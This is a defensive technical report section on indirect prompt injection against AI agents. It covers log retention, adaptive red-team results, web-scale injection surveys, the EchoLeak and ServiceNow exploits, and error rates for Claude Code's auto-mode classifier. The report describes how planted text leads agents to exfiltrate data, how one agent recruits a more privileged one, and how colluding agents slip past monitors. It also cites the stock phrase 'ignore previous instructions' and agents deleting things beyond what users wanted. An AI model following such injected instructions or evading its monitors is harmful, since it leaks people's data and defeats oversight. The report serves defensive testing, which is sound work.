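Suppose the gate runs in log-only mode, and the notification agent emails the applicants' details to the attacker. The event record shows an email to an outsider whose address came from an applicant's record. That matches a precise rule, so the system copies the task's locked text into a held file before the seven days run out. Two people approve opening the file, and the investigators find out whose details the email contained.

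They then submit the attacker's address to the matching service, which reports any other task that sent something to that address in the past 90 days, without anyone having to read unrelated messages. An attacker who used a new address each time would avoid this match, although the domain might still reveal them.

If the company discovered the attack on day 40, the locked text would already be gone. The event record would still identify by number every record the database agent returned, so the company could warn everyone whose details might have leaked. Some of those people would be warned unnecessarily. This is a real drawback of short retention, but sending precautionary warnings to a few hundred applicants seems preferable to keeping every message for months.

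Investigators should view the text in software that only displays it. If they paste it into an agent with tools, the planted instruction could work again.

### Why model providers want to keep prompts

Users' privacy depends on the model provider as well as the company's own log, because each agent sends its text to the provider. Many companies in regulated industries have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that discarding this data makes some attacks too hard to detect.

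Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a 30-day retention rule that applies to its most capable models from 9 June 2026. It argues mainly that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Checking each request and then discarding it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers have used stolen customer credentials, and that this misuse is difficult to spot without a record of normal traffic.

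The same reasoning applies inside the job-applicant system, where someone could submit ten applications, each with a different version of an injection. Fuller logs also help after an attack. For example, Wang's backward tracing matched the words of an outgoing message against earlier text, which requires keeping that text.

The privacy argument against retention is that it exposes everyone's data in order to catch a few attackers. Applicants didn't choose the model provider and probably don't know its name. Anthropic's customers told the company that strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. They also said they would have to notify their own customers and change contracts if another company stored their data. Anthropic expected these objections and wrote in its risk report that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have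 come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

Anthropic's announcements don't report how many attacks retention caught that single-request checks would have missed. The argument for retention is plausible, since some attack patterns clearly span more than one request, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period or that the provider has to keep the text.

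OpenAI and Anthropic have both since moved towards customer-controlled storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its system, Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's systems or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards similarly lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts and sends them alerts.

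This keeps the text away from the provider's staff, but the customer still has to protect it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also needs people to handle the alerts. Neither announcement mentions indirect prompt injection, so a company shouldn't rely on these services to detect an attack on its own agents.

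### What zero-data-retention contracts leave out

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers need its approval for zero retention. The main terms in the two companies' documentation, as of late 2026, are:

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Leaves customer content out of abuse-monitoring logs | Doesn't store prompts or responses after replying |
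| Most capable models | OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a model for a particular customer, with written notice | 30-day retention, unless the customer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or has special permission |
| Flagged content | Keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review | May keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years |
| Agents hosted by the provider | Not eligible; some data stays until the customer deletes it | Not eligible, with an exception for self-hosted agents; transcripts stay until the customer deletes them |

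If OpenAI withdraws zero retention, it applies either Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own systems and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks, and its staff may then read content that a classifier has flagged.

An injected instruction to steal data might trigger one of Anthropic's safety classifiers, and the flagged request could contain hundreds of applicants' details. Under the exception for flagged content in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may then keep those details for up to two years because of something one applicant wrote. It also keeps the classifier's scores for flagged chats for up to seven years. Neither company publishes a false positive rate in these terms, so customers can't estimate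 how much harmless text the exceptions cover.

A developer has to check each feature separately, because zero retention at either company doesn't cover uploaded files that the provider stores, and third-party tools follow their suppliers' rules. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service need to check the cloud provider's terms instead.

The contract doesn't cover the company's own telemetry either. Anthropic can export OpenTelemetry records to a monitoring service that the customer chooses, but that service's retention and access rules then apply. If the job-applicant company sent full messages there and kept the default settings, every applicant's details could remain in a monitoring dashboard despite the company's zero-retention contract with its model provider.

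## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A company that has built a policy gate, separated data from instructions and set up its logs still needs to know whether an attacker can get through. Most of the results so far come from attacks that researchers wrote before the test and never changed. A real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. In an adaptive test, people who know how the defence works revise their attacks after each failure until they succeed or give up.

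### Why a defence can pass a fixed test and fail in use

Developers often test a defence on the same kind of attacks they used to build it. A good score may then mean only that the defence recognises familiar wording, as PromptGuard seemed to do with orders to ignore previous instructions. Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 use algorithms to search for injections that work, but researchers still test defences mainly on hand-written templates.

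In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the testers had not used to develop them. The model is now old, so neither figure describes current systems, but the gap shows that testing only existing attacks can greatly underestimate how often an attacker who adapts will succeed.

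Fixed tests can also use tasks that are too easy to defend. In the AutoDojo experiments, Ma and colleagues found that defences held up best when the user specified exactly what to do. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request let a detail or an action depend on text that an attacker could write.

Attackers don't need much information to adapt. AutoDojo improved its attacks over a small number of attempts, knowing only whether each one had worked. In the job-applicant system, an attacker can find this out by checking their inbox for the stolen data.

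### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Ten of the defences protect against prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model.

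| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, repeating the user's request, RPO | More than 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | More than 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
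| Uses a hidden check | DataSentinel, MELON | Every trial for DataSentinel; 95% for MELON, or 76% if the attacker didn't know how it worked |

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested restricts an agent's actions through rules outside the model. Their paper cites CaMeL but doesn't test it or any policy gate. MELON comes closest, since it runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. But it depends on how a model behaves after reading the hostile text.

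The study is therefore a strong argument against relying on a model to resist or recognise injections, but it gives no direct evidence about gates or CaMeL. To defeat those designs, an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, as in the 51 attacks that got past ROPE. An adaptive test of a gate should focus mainly on finding such actions.

One objection is that these attackers had more help than an outsider would. The automated attacks on filters had access to the filter's confidence score, and the human testers watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. Their percentages are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attackers, because filters need few resources.

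They also tried both automated search and human testers on some of the scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of these, and the human testers, as a group, succeeded in all of them. A company that relies only on an automated tool will probably miss some weaknesses.

### A test procedure

The following procedure uses a copy of the system with test accounts and invented applicants:

1. Write down the harmful outcomes before writing any attacks. For the job-applicant system, these could be an email of applicants' data to an outsider, a link to an outside site in Julie's summary, and a change to an applicant's record.
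2. Write code that checks for each outcome in the email account, Slack and the database.
3. Choose a set of ordinary tasks, including some that depend on what an agent reads. Run them with and without the defences to measure benign utility.
4. Add hostile text at every entry point on the system's map, while the agents work on the same tasks.
5. Test every handoff separately by putting hostile text directly into the message that one agent sends another.
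6. Run a fixed set of known attacks, and repair anything they break.
7. Give testers the design of the defences and let them revise their attacks after each result. Keep some tasks back, and try the best attacks on those at the end.
8. Report each harmful outcome separately, with the success rate after one attempt and after many.

Step 5 matters because a strong sanitiser at the entrance can hide a weak defence further in. If the sanitiser removes every planted instruction, the notification agent never receives one, and the attack doesn't test the gate on its email tool. Testers should also switch off one defence at a time to see whether the others stop the attack.

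The code in step 2 needs checking too. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker could raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, without achieving anything harmful, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

Test cases should add hostile text to the legitimate content, not replace it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the bill. No agent could complete that task, so failing it shouldn't count against the defence.

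An average success rate can hide how often the most harmful attacks succeed. CAISI found an average success rate of 57% across five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. A company would care far more about the attacks on its files, even if they succeeded less often.

### A public competition with 464 attackers

The largest of these adaptive tests was a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as successful only if it made the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, kept the agent's final answer from revealing that action to the user.

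Attackers succeeded at least once against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Some features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The organisers asked providers to switch off their safety filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Other features lowered the measured success rates. Each attack had only one turn to work, exploratory attempts counted as failures, and the concealment rule excluded many attempts in which the model took the harmful action. Counting unconcealed attacks too, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 and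 GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%.

Effort was also uneven, because participants could choose what to attack and a few skilled people had a large influence. The organisers judged each attack only once. For these reasons, the ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Neither measures a multi-agent system with its defences switched on.

### What 100 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts on the job-applicant system and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. (The Wilson interval used earlier gives 3.7%, because it is two-sided and allows 2.5% for error in each direction.)

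If no attack attempt succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that confidence level, testers need 299 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Repeated attempts make even a low attack success rate dangerous, as with the system-prompt warnings. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

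A defence that blocks all 100 attacks in a test could still let through 3% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Where independence fails

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Real attempts break this assumption in several ways, some of which make the results too high and others too low.

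Test attempts are often too similar to count as independent. If the 100 attempts consist of ten injections, each tried on ten nearly identical tasks, the injection's wording may determine almost every result. The test then has about ten independent attempts, and the upper limit on the attack success rate rises from 3% to 26%.

Repeating one attack can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, which raised average success from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, almost every attack would have worked at least once, so some attacks evidently fail for a reason that repetition doesn't remove.

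The competition shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Either some scenarios were much harder than others or participants concentrated on the ones where attacks were working.

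An attacker who finds a successful injection can improve their odds by using it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half worked again. An attacker who started with a 0.5% success rate would therefore have a rate of 50% or more when reusing a successful injection.

Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. The 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that the organisers selected for reruns succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, a pattern that CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

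A test report should give at least three figures: how many attempts the testers needed to find their best attack, how often that attack works when repeated, and the share of harmful outcomes they achieved within a set number of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100.

### What AgentDojo, LivePI and ORBIT can test

A company can save work by starting from a published test set. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing several agents together, so it is a useful addition to AgentDojo and LivePI, the OpenClaw test set.

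| | AgentDojo | LivePI | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One | One | Several, in a layout the tester chooses |
| Setting | Simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts | A real server with live test accounts | Browser, coding, desktop, customer-service and resource-sharing tasks |
| Attacks | 629 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal | 169 cases across seven entry points | Harmful user requests, planted instructions, compromised agents and collusion |
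| How it detects success | Code inspects the accounts | A model judges, and testers check real effects such as sent emails | Mostly a model's judgement |
| Best use | Comparing a defence with published results | Finding faults in the software around the model | Testing roles, layouts and compromised agents |

Testers can add new attacks to AgentDojo, so they can adapt them to the defence being tested. However, Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover a user who gives the agent several tasks in one session, where an injection could take effect during a later task that uses the tool the attack needs. The tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack in only 17% of AgentDojo's cases, so a defence that removes unneeded tools looks strong.

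LivePI can reveal faults that a simulation would miss. In tests of five models by Zhao and colleagues, the overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. On the most resistant model, 18 of 169 attacks succeeded, and 15 of those were group-chat attacks that worked on every model because of how OpenClaw labelled messages. Excluding those 15 cases, 3 of 154 attacks succeeded. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many cases come from each entry point. LivePI also uses a fixed set of attacks, which do not adapt to the defence.

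ORBIT has the broadest coverage for multi-agent systems, but its attacks are also fixed templates. It supports indirect prompt injection, but the main comparison of defences omits this type of attack. For planted instructions that pass from one agent to another, MultiAgentDojo is closer to the job-applicant system than any of the three.

### ORBIT's comparison of defences

Hagag and colleagues tested four defences on systems with a central orchestrator. The first was a set of security instructions in the system prompt. The second was a monitor, a separate model that judged each action on its own. The third was a guardian agent, which also judged each action but kept a record of earlier ones. The fourth was a dual-model defence, in which a second model summarised tool outputs before the agent read them. This is less strict than CaMeL, because the agent still reads text derived from untrusted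 content.

The table shows attack success for four of the tests:

| Defence | Harmful browser request | Request for malicious code | One compromised coding agent | Two colluding coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 11.2% | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions | 7% | 0% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 10% | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-model | 9% | 8.8% | 48% | 24% |

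The monitor and the guardian were by far the best defences against a single compromised agent, but neither measurably reduced collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless when judged separately. Security instructions worked well against harmful requests but had no measurable effect on an agent that was already compromised. A company that tested only one kind of attack could easily choose the wrong defence.

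These results have wide margins of error. The figures for coding agents are consistent with about 50 runs each, and the 95% interval around the monitor's 30% runs from 19% to 44%, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. Hagag and colleagues also used the most vulnerable model in each scenario, so differences between columns may come from the model. They learned little about the defences from a further test of collusion, on assigning software tasks, because the colluding agents gained nothing even when there was no defence. Testers should always confirm first that an attack works on the undefended system.

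The defences also differed in how much they disrupted ordinary work. The dual-model defence reduced the share of coding issues that agents resolved by 9.2 percentage points. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, but the agents usually tried again, and their completion rate did not measurably change. Making the monitor less sensitive removed the false alarms but raised the attack success rate from 12% to 30%.

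### Repeating the tests after a change

A test result applies to one combination of models, prompts, tools and rules. Rerunning saved attacks takes little effort and shows whether a change has reopened an old weakness, but the results overstate a new model's resistance because nobody wrote the attacks for it. In the competition reruns, 16% of the saved attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be more resistant, but the attacks included some that participants had developed against the older model and none developed against the newer one.

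The job-applicant system has six entry points and three harmful outcomes. Testing ten saved attacks for each combination, five times each, takes 900 runs. Repeating fifty ordinary tasks five times adds 250. At two minutes per run, with ten running at once, all 1,150 runs take about four hours, but the staff time costs more than the computing.

No study here measured how long this work takes for each release. The nearest evidence is that CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, which already existed. The following figures are rough estimates for a small system whose test set is already in place:

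| Change | What to repeat | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in an agent's prompt | Saved attacks and ordinary tasks | Half a day |
| New tool, or a new field in an existing tool | The same, plus an updated map and new attacks on that tool | 2 days |
| New model | The same as for a prompt, plus a new adaptive round with two testers for four days | 8 to 9 days |

With twelve prompt changes, four tool changes and two model changes a year, the total is 30 to 32 working days. A company that changes its agents every week would need to automate more of the checking or group its changes.

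The system can change without the company's involvement, for example when a provider updates a model under the same name. Using a fixed model version, where the provider offers one, prevents this, and rerunning the saved attacks every month can catch some of the remaining changes. New attacks also appear even when the system stays the same. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter, which is a reasonable interval for a new round of adaptive attacks if the agents handle data as sensitive as applicants' records.

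## Evidence from the open web and deployed products

Every test of a defence uses attacks planted by the testers, so it can't show how often an agent in real use encounters one. Evidence from outside the laboratory can help, but a company has to distinguish between how often injections occur, how often they succeed, and whether a deployed defence stopped them. A count of hostile web pages, for example, is evidence only of how often injections occur.

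### How common injections are on public web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to return random numbers.

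In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages were affected, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months. Adding the Censys and Shodan results to this count would overstate how common injections are, because the researchers searched those services specifically for pages containing the phrases.

Agents don't read pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, but higher rates on job-listing and shopping sites, even popular ones. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This doesn't show how long a typical injection lasts, because the researchers only checked the history of pages that still had one.

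### Who writes them, and why

Most of the injections were the work of a site's own operator. In the Common Crawl sample, operators wrote 81%. Another 18% came from content that other people supply to a site, such as job adverts, and 2% from users' comments. Khodayari and colleagues inferred these purposes from the wording:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
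| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. The job-applicant attack belongs in the last row, where nine of the 13 injections asked for the model's system prompt and four asked for other secrets. Another 48 promoted a job candidate, which an applicant is more likely to want than other applicants' details.

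### What a keyword search misses

A search for known phrases finds only injections that use them. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound, and warn that it may miss disguised injections and those in other languages. The choice of phrases also shaped their finding that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's current task, because many of the phrases were instructions to do that.

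Someone attacking a particular company would probably word an injection differently. The injections that got past SIC in adaptive tests looked like official notices and workflow descriptions, and a search for stock phrases would miss similar ones on the web. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a harmless page.

The bigger gap is that Common Crawl contains only public pages, not the private emails, support tickets and internal databases that many company agents read. The study could not have found the planted record in the job-applicant example, so the 13 attempts at data theft provide almost no evidence about the risk to that system.

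Only 43% of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl were real injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. A sanitiser that deleted every keyword match would therefore remove more harmless passages than hostile ones.

### Google's scan

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes a similar search of Common Crawl's monthly editions, which hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google searched for common phrases and used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people then reviewed the results. It found a similar mixture of pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests for AI agents to stay away. One page contained instructions for agents to open a second page that never finished loading, presumably to waste their operators' resources.

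Few injections aimed to steal data or delete files. Google judged most of them to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and saw little sign of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest among attackers, but it gives no counts. The rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which would mean very little, or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted the figure for differences in size between editions of the archive.

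Both studies found that most public injections are crude. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent searches would provide, because both searched the same archive with similar phrases and would have missed the same attacks.

### How page format changes the result

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections, each with the page it came from. They asked 13 models to summarise four versions of each page, and the models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

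| Page format | What the model receives | Followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source code and the technical headers sent with it | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text did worst, following 8.0% of injections. The other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4% in that format.

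Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the source code. A model reading the source can see that a sentence sits in a comment or has the same colour as its background, which makes the sentence look suspicious. Plain text lacks these clues, so the hidden sentence reads like part of the article.

The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some runs failed when the page was too long for the model. Leaving out those runs raises the rate only from 1.1% to 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to 0.3% for raw responses, so they can't explain the whole gap.

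About half of the injections in the full collection were in the technical headers, which only the raw response includes. The format therefore affects whether an injection reaches the model as well as whether the model follows it. If some of the 100 injections never appeared in the plain text, the models followed more than 3.9% of those that reached them.

Many agents convert web pages to plain text because it is shorter and cheaper to process. The converter should delete hidden elements before it removes the code that hides them.

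The percentages are a poor guide to an agent's security because the models only wrote summaries, had no tools, and faced mostly crude injections. The 5,200 runs also reused the same 100 injections, so they provide much less evidence than 5,200 independent tests would. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove that the attack failed.

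### Two failures in deployed products

EchoLeak and the ServiceNow case both reached the agent through private business data, which the web studies couldn't examine, rather than through a public web page.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and company files. The security research group Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send one email that got Copilot to pass private information to an outside server, without the user clicking anything.

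Copilot had several relevant controls. A classifier looked for injections but didn't recognise the email as an attack. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed one. A browser rule limited which servers could supply images, but it allowed a trusted Microsoft service that could forward the data elsewhere. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

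Three layers failed in one attack, so multiplying their separate failure rates may underestimate how often they fail together. Each layer checked for something bad in the text or its destination. None enforced the simpler rule that an outsider's email must not control what happens to the user's other files.

The ServiceNow case involved several agents. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share tasks. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed that a user with few privileges could leave an instruction in a record for a colleague's agent to read. That agent then recruited a more powerful one, which could read or change records that the user was not allowed to access, because the agents were using the permissions of the colleague who had started the task.

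AppOmni ran the attack with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. The attack exploited the default configuration, which put agents in the same team and let them discover each other. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Customers therefore have to reduce the risk themselves, for instance by separating agents into smaller teams and requiring approval for powerful actions.

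This is the same weakness as in the OMNI-LEAK experiments, but in a commercial product. Researchers found and reported both flaws, so the cases show that the attacks could work in deployed software, but not how many criminals have tried something similar.

### Vendors' figures with safeguards on and off

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The most useful cards report how often attacks succeed with and without safeguards, so a customer can see how much of the protection comes from the model.

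Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports attack success rates for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a company can't assume that a figure measured on one kind of task will hold for another.

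Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% on computer-use tasks, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's June 2026 card reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Anthropic ran those agent tests without its production safeguards. In November, the company announced the release of a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

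Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best recent comparison with safeguards on and off. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack two coding agents, its own Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The testers ran each of 72 attack scenarios ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting.

| Agent and model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
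|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. With so few attacks left to stop, the test can't show how much Claude Code's safeguards contribute. The Codex result is more informative about safeguards, because successes fell from 137 to 42.

There are several reasons to be cautious about comparing the two products. The testers developed the attacks on an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to either product's safeguards. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its safeguard by the time Anthropic published the figures.

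Where the measured rate is zero, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.5% if all 720 attempts were independent, and about 5% if the ten repeats of each scenario nearly always end the same way.

Figures from a competitor are also a weak basis for judging OpenAI or Google. Google doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve the problem once and move on.

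### Claude Code's auto mode and handoffs between agents

Auto mode, the safeguard in the Claude Code row of that table, replaces most of the agent's permission requests with an automatic check. It also covers handoffs between agents. It is one of the few deployed controls for which a vendor has published error rates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. The first scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones. In the second, a classifier checks risky tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This makes it harder for planted text, or the agent itself, to lead the classifier to allow an action.

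When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the classifier first checks the task and can block it. Anthropic says this is because a bad task looks fully authorised once it reaches the sub-agent, which is the problem behind boundary laundering. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

In the job-applicant system, the first check, at delegation, would be the most valuable. The classifier could compare the employee's request for a Slack message with the notification agent's task, which also mentioned an outside email address. But even with tool results hidden, the classifier can still see hostile text that an agent has copied into a tool call, as the orchestrator does here with the summary. If the delegation check missed the attack, the classifier could still block the email when the notification agent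 tried to send it. A warning after the sub-agent had finished would come too late to stop the email.

Anthropic doesn't give separate error rates for the handoff checks. Its figures for the classifier are:

| Version | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
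| Both stages, as deployed | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage looks more closely at whatever the first stage flags, which removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, for example by deleting things, rather than from injections. With so few cases, the 95% interval around 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

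In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to an irreversible deletion. A gate that requires the user to have named the exact recipient or file would avoid some of these mistakes but would cause more interruptions.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, test the classifier with synthetic attacks. After improvements, the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks secret, and the classifier caught about half of the secret ones it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

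### Automatic checks compared with human approval

Anthropic also measured approval fatigue, which the research on policy gates had not tested. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

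The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than employees would, and 13.6% may be too low for a company's own staff. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a company should save human approval for a few important actions, such as emailing applicants' data, because people who have already approved fifty harmless requests are unlikely to notice a harmful one.

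Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task, so the comparison wasn't controlled. The sample was also limited to flagged sessions from customers who allow Anthropic to use their data.

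Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any classifier could stop an attack in which a malicious software package contains what look like normal set-up instructions, since following such instructions is part of a coding agent's job.

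Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and concerned permissions, not injections, so the rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's. The rate was high partly because many of the risky actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Even a very accurate classifier would have missed those edits.

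### What deployment records leave out

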